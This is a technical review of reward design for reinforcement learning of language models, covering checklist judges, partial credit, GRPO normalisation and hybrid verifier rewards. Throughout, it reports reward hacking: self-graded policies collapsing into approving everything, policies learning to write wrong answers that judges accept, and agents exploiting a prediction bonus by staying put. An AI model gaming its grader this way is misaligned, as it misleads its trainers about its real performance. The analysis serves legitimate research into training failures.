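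The judge can be too weak for training to help. When a frozen copy of the untrained policy graded responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the IFEval score ended at 73.8, almost unchanged from the start of training.

### One judgment for the whole answer

Cohere also trained policies on a single yes-or-no judgment of the whole answer. With the 20B judge, the policy trained on the checklist scored 84.2 on IFEval and the one trained on the single judgment scored 80.8. With the 120B judge, the scores were 85.0 and 85.6. *Soft-SVeRL* concludes that splitting the task helps most when the judge is noisy. That is plausible, but a 3.4-point lead in one pair of runs is modest evidence for it.

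The result with the larger judge is a problem for the theory. GPT-OSS-120B recognised 86% of met items but only 55% of correct answers, so the checklist should have had a large advantage. The paper suggests that the single judgment was better than its measured accuracy indicates, because some of its disagreements with the rules were reasonable. For example, a judge may reject a list of two science fiction books because it classes *1984* as political fiction, while the program only counts the items and checks the closing phrase.

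The paper also reports that a condition on bias held for 81.5% of sampled answers with both judges. For wrong answers, the condition is α'Δ ≤ q' − q, which limits Δ to 0.09 for the smaller judge and 0.005 for the larger one. A typical prompt has few constraints, so a wrong answer can satisfy the condition only if it meets none of them. The other answers in the 81.5% are correct ones, for which partial credit doesn't arise, so the figure doesn't broadly support using it.

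With the 120B judge, training on the checklist reward still gave slightly better results on mathematics, which was not in the training data, scoring 90.2% on MATH500 against 88.0% for the binary reward. The paper suggests that graded feedback shapes learning better than a binary judgment. But the two rewards differ in more than scale, because the checklist also gives the judge specific things to look for. A cleaner test would keep the item judgments and change only how the trainer combines them.

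### Paying only for complete answers

He, Li and colleagues ran that test at Meta (*AdvancedIF*, 2025). They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using the same checklists and judge for every reward. The test counted only answers that met every item.

| Reward | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.4 |
| Share of items met | 53.6 |
| Half share, half all-or-nothing | 55.7 |
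| All-or-nothing | 58.1 |

All-or-nothing rewards produced three times the gain of partial credit, which is direct evidence against rewarding incomplete answers. The category scores should be read with some caution, though. Partial credit scored 64.4% on multi-turn conversations, well above the 56.4% for all-or-nothing rewards, but only 49.8% on complex single prompts, below the untrained model. The three category scores in the mixed reward's row average 52.8, not the printed 55.7.

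He and colleagues suggest that partial credit lets in more noise from the item judgments, which seems to contradict the argument for averaging. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates and four independent items, the two rewards differ little in the comparison that matters most, between a correct answer and one that misses a single item. Requiring four yes replies separates them by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 for the fraction of yes replies. Averaging helps more with answers that miss several items. Their policy also started with about half of its answers complete, so most groups probably contained both successes and failures. Partial credit helps more when complete answers are so rare that an all-or-nothing reward gives every answer in most groups the same score.

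*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar harm on medical questions. Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO and tested on whether its answers were appropriate, using doctor-written criteria that were not part of training. When the reward was the sum of the checklist items, the model scored 26.0. It scored 34.9 when the same items were grouped and a group earned reward only if all its items held, and 36.7 when the judge gave one overall score for the whole checklist. The untrained model scored 54.1, so summing the items explains only part of the drop.

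Graded rewards were not themselves the cause. In another version that rewrote each group of checklist items as a single criterion, allowing partial credit within groups lowered the score only from 36.8 to 36.3. Putting all the items into one all-or-nothing group gave 36.9, but in about two thirds of the sampled answer groups, every answer then received the same reward.

A trainer can also keep partial credit but reduce it. The self-grading algorithm in *Soft-SVeRL* gives a complete answer a reward of 1 and an incomplete answer β times the share of checklist items it meets. With β = 0.5, the near misses in the group of eight above get an advantage of −0.36 instead of +0.16. If every answer in a group is incomplete, β has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

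### When the policy grades itself

Running a separate judge takes a lot of compute, so Cohere also tried letting the policy judge its own answers with its current weights. Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps while the measured reward rose. *Soft-SVeRL* calls this failure "always-yes collapse", because the judge comes to approve nearly every item whether or not the answer meets it.

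One of the two causes the paper gives is that the policy and the judge share blind spots. A model tends to be overconfident about the answers it writes most easily, and those are the answers it has to judge.

The other cause is the shared weights. With a separate judge, the policy can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge scores higher. When one network both writes and grades the answers, an update can also raise the reward by making the grading more lenient, and the two can't be told apart from the reward alone.

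GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so training on the answers alone contains no term that directly pushes the judge towards yes. VeriFree's update, by contrast, deliberately includes a term for the changing scorer. For this second cause to operate under GRPO, the judge must become lenient either as a side effect of changes to shared weights or because training also updates its judgments. In Cohere's failed run, the judge's own reward signal trained both the answering and judging roles.

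If the judge approved everything, all the rewards in a group would be equal, and training would stop rather than make the policy worse. The 19-point drop suggests that the judge favoured worse answers over better ones before it reached that state, or that training the judge damaged the policy's ability to write.

### Repairs to self-grading

Cohere keeps the shared weights but adds two measures meant to keep the judge accurate. The model judges each item several times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are yes. Cohere also trains the model as a judge on examples with known labels, so that its standard for a met item depends on something other than its own answers.

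More examples come from the policy's recent answers. Items with at least 75% yes votes become positive examples, items with at most 37.5% become negative ones, and training excludes those in between. These examples cover the kind of answer the judge currently has to grade, but the model still produces their labels.

Finally, a penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on answers that failed at least one item. It leaves complete answers alone, so it doesn't teach the judge to reject everything. Its strength matters, as these IFEval scores after 100 steps show:

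| Safeguards | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.6 |
| Recent answers added | 76.3 |
| 8 votes instead of 3 | 77.0 |

The best result is 3.1 points above the untrained policy. It comes after 100 steps, whereas the collapse took 400, so it doesn't show that the repairs prevent collapse in a long run. Separate judges did much better with the same DeepSeek-R1 checklists, reaching 82.4 and 84.0 after 200 steps. The repairs also need labelled judgments, which weakens the case for self-grading where no reliable judge exists.

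### Self-grading with verdicts

Neither cause of the collapse depends on partial credit. A model that grades an answer as a whole can approve a wrong one for the same reasons that it approves a checklist item that the answer fails.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training on yes-or-no verdicts can raise a judge's acceptance rate without raising accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems with little room for reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones, using preference optimisation rather than GRPO. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Changes to the judge's weights can't fully explain the rise, because the policy also learned to write wrong answers that were more likely to be accepted. The original judge, kept fixed, accepted 65% of wrong answers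 before training and 89% afterwards.

The judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1% when it had to commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer. This works for maths problems with a single answer, but the judge has no comparable solution to work out when a checklist item is whether a letter sounds polite.

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with binary verdicts from a fixed copy of the starting model, so training the policy couldn't make the judge more lenient. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With three of the four judge prompts, the policy found ways to get wrong answers accepted. With the most explicit prompt, it improved about as much as a policy trained with an exact checker. A policy can therefore exploit blind spots it shares with the judge even when the two don't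 share weights, but clear instructions can sometimes limit this.

The shared-weights problem should affect verdicts too, though perhaps more slowly. On a checklist of K items, one extra yes raises a partial-credit reward by 1/K, while an all-or-nothing reward changes only when the last failed item passes. Partial credit gives a lenient judge more ways to change the ranking. Cohere's experiments don't test this, because they don't compare the two rewards under self-grading.

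Using the same weights to answer and judge doesn't always lead to collapse. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B use its current weights to judge its own medical answers item by item under GRPO, and trained it only on the answers. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, the model scored 0.486 and 0.500 in two runs, compared with 0.446 when a fixed copy did the judging. GPT-4.1 did the final scoring, and the model's agreement with doctors' judgments didn't fall during training.

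The model was also more than four times the size of Cohere's, and doctors had written the checklists, so the experiment doesn't show which difference prevented the collapse. HealthBench also adds up points for the items an answer meets. Ye and colleagues found that the answers became longer and less clear as the total rose, a problem this kind of score can hide.

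## Small score differences where every attempt fails

When every answer in a group fails, checklist scores and rewards that include a small graded bonus can still differ between answers. Standard-deviation normalisation enlarges these differences until they count as much as the difference between success and failure. This can severely harm performance, as *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows. Agents trained only on success or failure solved about half of their household tasks, while agents that could also earn a bonus of at most a hundredth of the success reward ended up solving almost none.

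Wang, an independent researcher, compared 74 training runs and registered predictions before the results came in. Most settings have only one run, so small differences between settings mean little, but the collapse is too large to be due to chance.

### The task and the bonus

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household chores, such as finding an object and putting it in the right place. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, writes an action and reads the result, for up to 50 steps. The reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for each invalid action.

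An agent learns slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so trainers often add smaller rewards along the way. In Wang's version, the agent also predicts its next observation: where it will be, whether it will see any objects, and what state a container will be in. A program compares the prediction with what happens and gives it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus at step t is the change in this score, times a coefficient λ that is normally 0.1:

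bonus = λ × (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

The intermediate scores cancel when these changes are summed over an episode, so the total is λ times the change from the first score to the last. It therefore always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. By a well-known theorem, bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged if Φ doesn't depend on the policy. Here Φ is a score of the agent's own predictions, which depend on the policy, so the theorem doesn't apply.

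The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 150 updates, each on eight tasks with four attempts per task. The software treats every step as a separate sample and normalises the steps from a group's four attempts together, in a pool of up to 200 steps. The bonuses cancel over an episode, but normalisation works on individual steps, where the prediction score keeps rising and falling. A large pool also allows extreme advantages. If one sample differs and the rest are identical, its advantage is below 2 in a pool of four but about 14 in a pool of 200.

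### Why a smaller bonus is no weaker

Suppose that all four attempts fail without any invalid actions. Let d_i be the change in the prediction score at sample i. The reward is then λd_i, the mean reward is λ times the mean of the d_i, written d̄, and the standard deviation is λ times their standard deviation, σ_d. With the small constant ε in the denominator, the advantage is

A_i = λ(d_i − d̄) / (λσ_d + ε) ≈ (d_i − d̄) / σ_d

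The coefficient λ cancels when the rewards are normalized, apart from the effect of ε. Wang's software sets ε to 0.000001, so if σ_d is 0.3, the advantages would halve only if λ fell to about 0.000003.

The coefficient works as intended when an attempt succeeds. The reward of 10 then raises the pool's standard deviation to at least 0.7, so a bonus of 0.1 shifts an advantage by at most about 0.14. The same bonus therefore determines the advantages when the agent never solves a task, but has a negligible effect otherwise.

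Invalid actions complicate the result. If p_i is the penalty at sample i and p̄ is the mean penalty, the advantage in a failed group is

A_i = (λ(d_i − d̄) − (p_i − p̄)) / (std(λd − p) + ε)

Now λ cancels only if the bonus causes most of the spread. If the penalty causes most of it, the bonus hardly affects the update. If the two contribute similar amounts, changing λ shifts the balance between them.

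Wang tested the prediction by training with three coefficients:

| Coefficient λ | Size of advantages in failed groups | Final success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0 |

Making the bonus ten times smaller didn't shrink the advantages or prevent the collapse. But the run with λ at 0.01 may not have met the formula's condition throughout. Its bonus can't have a standard deviation above 0.01, and the penalty's standard deviation exceeds that once about 1% of steps are invalid. In a separate check on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 17% of a healthy agent's actions were invalid, compared with 0.5% of a collapsed agent's. The penalty may therefore have caused most of the reward spread in failed groups early on, and the bonus most of it once invalid actions became rare. Wang didn't log how much each contributed.

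### How the agents collapsed

With the usual coefficient of 0.1, the 4B agent's success rate reached 34.4% after 25 updates, began to fall at about update 45 and hit zero at update 85. A second run also ended at zero. The 1.7B agent reached zero at update 30 and the 8B agent at update 65. Wang had predicted that the largest model would reach zero last.

The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. When Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7B agent, it visited 1.25 locations per episode and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21% for a healthy agent. The paper's title refers to the old puzzle of why people don't just stay in a dark room if, as some theories hold, the brain tries to minimise surprise.

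The collapse reinforces itself. When every attempt at a task fails, the update favours steps that improve prediction, and staying put is easy to predict. The agent then solves fewer tasks, so more groups consist entirely of failures. In a run with eight attempts per task, the share of such groups rose from between 50% and 60% to 100% and stayed there. With the total number of attempts held constant, success fell to zero sooner with groups of 16 (update 80) than with groups of eight (update 135).

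Once predictions are perfect, the bonus no longer varies, and there are no successes to learn from. This may explain why nothing Wang tried revived a collapsed agent. Gradually reducing λ to zero didn't help when success had already started falling by the time λ became small. Reducing it to zero earlier, while success was still rising, avoided the collapse and gave a final success rate of 40.1%.

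### Removing the division

One change, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, prevented the collapse from the start. The table compares this with other settings for the 4B model. The first success rate is the average of the last six checks during training, and the second is from a larger test of 140 games after training.

| Reward | Division | Success in training (%) | Success on 140 games (%) |
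|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Yes | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Task and bonus | Yes | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Task and bonus | No | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Task only | No | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| Task and bonus, skipping failed groups | Yes | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Task and random noise | Yes | 23.4 | – |

Without the division, a success is again worth a hundred times the largest possible bonus. Even then, the agent did at least as well without the bonus. Dropping the division may also have helped when there was no bonus, possibly because the division also enlarges the invalid-action penalty in failed groups. The success rate was 57.9% without the division and 42.9% with it. But the 57.9% comes from one run, and two more runs of ordinary GRPO scored 40.7% and 48.6%.

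Results from other algorithms suggest the same cause. RLOO, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation, reached 40.6% in training with the bonus and 44.8% without it. REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, reached 48.4% with the bonus and 55.2% without it. PPO, which uses a value model instead of group statistics, reached 37.5% with the bonus. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that adds finer groups of steps and still divides within groups, collapsed to zero.

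The problem can also arise in groups where not every attempt fails. WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives a graded score for how well a purchase matches the request. With a catalogue of 1,000 products, adding the bonus cut the share of perfect purchases from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. Wang attributes the drop to differences in the prediction score outweighing those in the task score from the beginning.

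### Noise that the agent can't control

To separate the effect of amplified noise from that of exploitation, Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by the same amount from step to step but that the agent couldn't raise. The agent's success rate ended at 23.4%, less than half that of ordinary GRPO, but it didn't get stuck at zero. Amplified noise can therefore do serious damage by itself, but the complete collapse seems to also require that the agent can learn to raise the score.

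These two conditions don't guarantee a collapse. Wang also tried a bonus for improvements in prediction accuracy, which the agent could influence and which varied throughout training. Agents trained with this bonus scored 28.1% and 34.4% in two runs, worse than without it, but they didn't collapse. In another run, the bonus depended on the confidence the agent reported. The reported confidence rose to its ceiling almost immediately, which left little variation for the division to amplify. That agent scored 38.6% on the 140 games.

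### Quality plus noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* treats a soft score as the answer's true quality, f, plus a random error. If the error has variance τ², the share of the reward variance that reflects quality is

Var(f) / (Var(f) + τ²)

Suppose τ is 0.1 on two prompts, and quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the first and 0.03 on the second. Quality then accounts for 90% of the reward variance on the first prompt but only 8% on the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives both prompts the same total squared advantage. Without the division, the second prompt gets about a ninth as much as the first. The division doesn't change the mixture of quality and error within a prompt, so it does harm by giving uninformative prompts too much influence over the shared network.

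The paper tests this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 user prompts with a reward model's scores. Some versions multiply each score by a measure of how different the answer is from the others in its group. These are the win rates, in per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Reward | AlpacaEval, division | AlpacaEval, no division | Arena-Hard writing, division | Arena-Hard writing, no division |
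|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Removing the division improved five of the six results, by 3.5 to 7.0 points. The sixth fell by 0.9 points, well within its margin of error. Part of the gain may come from a change in update size, which the comparison doesn't isolate. τ is zero for exact right-or-wrong rewards on maths problems, which fits the finding that the division made little difference there.

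A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time, so its errors are not quite as random as the formula assumes. A policy can learn which kinds of answer the reward model overrates. A soft score's errors can therefore resemble Wang's random numbers at first and become more like the prediction bonus as training continues.

### The bound in RAGEN-2

*RAGEN-2* works out how much reward noise reaches the gradient. Let V be the variance of the rewards on one prompt, σ² the part of V that comes from noise, and G the number of attempts. With the division, the gradient's expected squared error is at least

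(1/G) × (σ²/V) × E‖∇ log π‖²

The last factor is the average squared length of an answer's direction. The gradient multiplies each reward error by that direction and divides it by √V. Averaging over G attempts then divides the variance by G. The proof treats V as known, although GRPO estimates it from the same few attempts.

This minimum error can't grow without limit as V shrinks, because V includes σ² and the ratio σ²/V therefore can't exceed 1. The ratio reaches 1 when the rewards differ only by noise. Without the division, the minimum contains σ² instead of σ²/V. The noise then stays the same however close the rewards are, while the useful part of the gradient shrinks as the answers become more alike in quality.

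GRPO gives rewards of (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.55) the same advantages, −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Subtracting only the mean would give advantages of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for the first group and −0.05, 0 and +0.05 for the second. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, they account for about 1.5% of the reward variance in the first group and could easily account for all of it in the second.

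*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* avoids amplifying such errors by training without the division. Its reward combines a checklist score, an overall score and checks run by a program. Four models trained this way improved by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks, though these gains reflect the whole method, not just the missing division.

### The case for keeping the division

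The division helps when a judge scores good answers above bad ones but within a narrow range on some prompts. It also lets a trainer switch reward models without first matching their scales.

Wang accepts Ge and colleagues' argument that the division acts as an adaptive step size and speeds up learning when reward differences reflect the task. Optimisers such as Adam, which Wang and *RAGEN-2* both used, already adjust the overall step size to recent gradients, so the division mainly adds a balance between prompts in the same batch.

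That balance can matter when successes are rare. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dividing by the standard deviation raised pass rates on the hardest prompts. *RAGEN-2* also compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid and earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. GRPO's success rate peaked at 70.9% and Dr. GRPO's at 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a point of each other. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length, which may explain some or all of the FrozenLake gap, but the gap is large enough to make removing the standard deviation everywhere look risky.

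The division may also explain why, in Su and colleagues' experiments, GRPO learned from an untuned verifier's soft scores while REINFORCE and RLOO made the policy worse.

### Skipping groups

A trainer can keep dividing by each group's standard deviation but skip the groups where this does the most harm. Wang skipped every group in which all attempts failed. This prevented the collapse, but the agent scored 40.7% on the 140 games, compared with 52.9% when Wang removed the division instead. The filter discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each update, and Wang still divided by the standard deviation in the remaining groups.

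Such a filter has to check whether the attempts succeeded. If it only removes groups with identical rewards, it will keep the failed groups, because the bonus makes their rewards differ.

Skipping these groups also prevents the model from learning from ranked failures. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that late in one training run, fewer than 40% of prompts still produced both right and wrong answers, so skipping the others would waste most of the sampling.

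*RAGEN-2* filters by reward variance instead. At each update, it ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. Under GRPO, this raised the peak success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%. *RAGEN-2* attributes the drop to FrozenLake prompts having similar variances, which led the filter to discard useful data. High variance can also come from luck. When *RAGEN-2* made at least 80% of the moves on FrozenLake random, the filter's advantage disappeared.

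### Normalising over the batch

REINFORCE++ uses a batch-wide divisor, so a few successes anywhere in the batch keep the bonus small. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all four attempts in a group fail 66% of the time, but all 32 attempts in one of Wang's batches fail only 3% of the time. When a whole batch does fail, the coefficient cancels as it does within a group.

Because all prompts share one divisor, this method no longer balances their influence. Prompts on which the judge's scores vary more have more influence, as they do without division.

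Another option is to normalise the task reward and the bonus separately, then multiply the bonus's advantage by λ, so that λ again controls the strength of the bonus. Wang's two runs with this method succeeded on 27.9% and 32.1% of the 140 games, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% without a bonus. Separate normalisation limits the strength of the bonus but keeps it near that limit even when the raw differences are tiny, whereas subtracting only the mean lets the bonus shrink with those differences.

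### Replacing scores with ranks

Niu and colleagues replace the scores with ranks. If rank 1 is the best and R is the lowest rank in the group, an answer of rank k gets

reward = (R − k) / (R − 1)

Rank-based rewards always run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. On writing tasks, training on ranks from two reward models worked better in most domains than training on their raw scores.

Replacing scores with ranks limits the effect of an unusual score. If a judge gives seven failed answers 0.02 and the eighth 0.40, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65. With eight distinct ranks, the best answer always gets +1.53. The standard deviation of the ranks is also the same for every such group, so dividing by it no longer gives some prompts more weight than others.

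But ranks discard the size of every difference, even if the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation. Rewards of (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.55) both become (0, 0.5, 1). If a judge can barely tell eight failures apart, ranking still puts them in order, and an order that is mostly guesswork counts as much as one based on clear differences.

For maths and logic, Niu and colleagues got better results by adding a rank term to the correctness verdict. A coefficient sets the size of that term, but if every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient, just as it cancels λ in ALFWorld. Their method also caps the advantage a wrong answer can receive, which would limit the harm.

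## Scores that rank answers within a verdict

Niu and colleagues' rank term keeps the correctness verdict as the main reward and uses a soft score only to order the answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole reward on the same principle. Its method, HERO, developed at Meta, combines a rule-based checker with a reward model, whose score ranks only answers that received the same verdict from the checker. Training with HERO produced a better model than training with either grader alone, by nine points in one setting. But the verdict protects training less than it seems to if GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

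### A strict checker and a generous reward model

Tao and colleagues first measured how well graders handle maths answers that are hard to check, such as a list of number pairs that a model can write in many formats. Three language models each answered 250 problems. The reward model among the graders was AceMath-7B-RM, which scores maths solutions and needs a cut-off to turn its scores into verdicts.

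| Grader | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Best rule | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B verifier model | 49.5 | 6.3 |
| Reward model, cut-off 1 | 91.7 | 46.4 |
| Reward model, cut-off 5 | 73.8 | 23.9 |
| Reward model, cut-off 7 | 62.4 | 18.1 |

No cut-off makes the reward model a good checker. With a cut-off of 7, it accepts almost a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects more correct ones than the best rule, which itself rejects nearly a third of them.

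### Two narrow bands

HERO gives each answer a position u between the lowest and highest reward-model scores among the answers with the same verdict:

u = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

rejected answer: reward = −α + 2α × u

accepted answer: reward = 1 − β + 2β × u

With α and β at 0.05, the values used for easily checked problems, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Every accepted answer outranks every rejected one as long as α + β is below 1. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so the only answer with a given verdict receives the lowest reward in its range.

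The table applies the formula to the eight answers from the earlier worked example, using the judge's probabilities as the scores and dividing by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Soft score | HERO reward | Advantage from HERO | Advantage from soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 1.05 | +1.84 | +1.84 |
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.95 | +1.61 | +1.41 |
| Wrong, slip in the last line | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.41 | +0.28 |
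| Wrong | 0.10 | −0.025 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| Wrong (three answers) | 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.61 | −0.71 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.05 | −0.64 | −0.85 |

The near miss now becomes less likely instead of more likely, though training pushes it down less than the other wrong answers.

In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, four scored 0.02 and four scored 0.03. Their HERO rewards are −0.05 and 0.05, because the formula stretches any difference in scores across the whole band. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as the raw scores would have produced.

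### HERO against the checker and the reward model

After a short round of supervised training, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem. They used either 2,000 problems whose generated answers had passed the rule or 2,000 whose answers had failed it. They call the second set hard to verify, but wrong answers also fail the rule, so many of these problems may instead be hard to solve.

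Four tests have answers that a rule can check. Two others, with 250 and about 750 questions, need GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Reward | Passed set, easily checked tests | Passed set, hard-to-check tests | Failed set, easily checked tests | Failed set, hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
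| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Verdicts alone | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO's average lead of 9.2 points over verdicts on the hard-to-check tests is too large to come only from the choice of test questions. The lead is 12.2 points on the smaller test, with a standard error of about 4, and 6.2 points on the larger, with a standard error of about 2.6. Variation between training runs could still account for part of the lead.

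HERO's lead on the hard-to-check tests is largest with the passed set, where the rule should least often reject correct answers. This suggests that HERO's benefit doesn't come mainly from giving credit to correct answers that the rule rejects. With the failed set, HERO leads verdicts by 9.4 points on the easily checked tests but leads the reward model alone by only 1.7, so most of that gain comes from having a reward model at all.

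A better verdict can also produce much of the improvement. When Tao and colleagues replaced the rule with yes-or-no verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on the passed set gave 62.5% on the hard-to-check tests, more than half of the way from 57.1% to HERO's 66.3%. The change made no difference on the easily checked tests.

HERO's gains were smaller on OctoThinker-8B, a weaker starting model. With the passed set, HERO scored 2.5 points higher than verdict rewards on the easily checked tests and 2.3 points higher on the others.

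When the reward model's score was the only reward, training on the failed set eventually made the policy's accuracy collapse. The average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. The results table lists 79.6% on MATH500 for this reward, so that figure must come from before the collapse or from another run. On the passed set, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

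### What the division leaves of the design

Tao and colleagues don't mention the standard deviation in their list of training settings, but HERO probably divides by it. They trained with GRPO in verl, an open-source library. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page, users who want Dr. GRPO need to turn this division off with a separate setting, so plain GRPO keeps it.

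If so, the band width α cancels in all-wrong groups, as Wang's bonus coefficient did, and the reward model has as much influence there as the verdict has in a mixed group. In the two examples above, the squared advantages sum to eight both times. If only the mean were subtracted, they would sum to 1.58 in the mixed group and 0.02 in the all-wrong group, and the reward model would be the minor supplement that Tao and colleagues describe.

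This may be why HERO works. The reward model's scores let the policy learn from groups that would otherwise give it nothing to learn from. If the rule rejects every answer in a group, a correct answer among them can still get a large positive advantage. In a mixed group, the same answer's reward is at most 0.05, and training still makes it less likely. But exploiting the reward model also has its full effect on training when every answer in the group is rejected, and the bands don't prevent this.

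HERO has another component that the division should cancel. It multiplies every reward in a group by a weight that grows with the standard deviation σ of the group's reward-model scores:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

where σ̄ is a running average of σ. In the main text, w_min is 0.5, w_max is 2 and k is 5, while the appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. The weight is meant to emphasise prompts on which the answers differ most. Since all the answers in a group share it, it drops out of the advantage.

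Yet the weight appeared to help. With it, the average on the easily checked tests rose from 60.8% to 62.0%, and accuracy on the 250-question test rose from 69.4% to 73.2%. Tao and colleagues may have applied the weight to the advantages, as their heading "advantage reweighting" suggests, or switched off the division. The 3.8-point gain on the 250-question test may also be chance, since it is within one standard error. The formula in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ICLR conference, still multiplies the reward by the weight.

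### Which answers to grade, and how widely

Graded rewards helped more on wrong answers than on correct ones. With graded rewards only for wrong answers, the model trained on the passed set scored 61.4% on the easily checked tests and 68.4% on hard-to-check questions. The comparison figures, apparently for graded rewards only on correct answers, were 59.4% and 62.2%. Training on verdicts alone gave 58.3% on the easily checked tests, so grading the wrong answers produced most of HERO's 3.7-point gain there.

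A band of 0.05 worked best on easily checked problems, and 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on a mixture of both sets. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these widths can only have mattered in groups with both verdicts. A wider band there separates answers with the same verdict more strongly, but it can also reinforce wrong answers, even though they all still score below every correct one. For example, a group of eight might have one correct answer, one wrong answer at the top of its band and six wrong answers at the bottom. With bands of 0.05, the mean reward is 0.0875 and the best wrong answer earns only 0.05. With bands of 0.1, the mean is 0.05 and the best wrong answer earns 0.1, which gives it a positive advantage.

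Tao and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum of the verdict and the reward-model score:

| Reward | Easily checked tests (%) | Hard-to-check questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, weight 0.1 on the verdict | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight 0.5 on the verdict | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, weight 0.9 on the verdict | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The sums did about as well as verdicts alone, possibly because of the scores' scale. If the sum used raw scores with equal weights, a wrong answer needed to score only one point above a correct one to earn the same reward, and AceMath's scores range over many points. Adding a score keeps correct answers above wrong ones when the scores vary by less than the gap between the verdicts. For example, verdict + 0.1 × s, with s between 0 and 1, ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, as HERO does. The experiment therefore counts only against adding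 scores whose scale isn't controlled.

Training can collapse even when every success scores higher than every failure. Wang's bonus was too small to lift a failure above a success, but the agents still collapsed because of what they learned from groups in which every attempt failed.

### A scorer for the groups that all fail

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses its learned scorer, a process reward model that scores each step of a solution, only when every answer in a group is wrong. Groups with both right and wrong answers get ordinary GRPO on the verdicts, and groups with only right answers produce no update. All-wrong groups are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH prompts, and it still did on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO.

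The method gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same solution, so a step gets credit for leading to good steps. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over every step in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The sum also depends on how many steps remain. Suppose one solution has three steps, each scored 0.9, and another has six, each scored 0.5. The sums at the first step are 2.7 and 3.0, so the first step of the longer, weaker solution gets the larger advantage, +1.51 against +1.14. The last step of the better solution gets −1.06 despite its high score. In Agrawal and colleagues' test, including later steps' scores still worked better than using each step's score alone.

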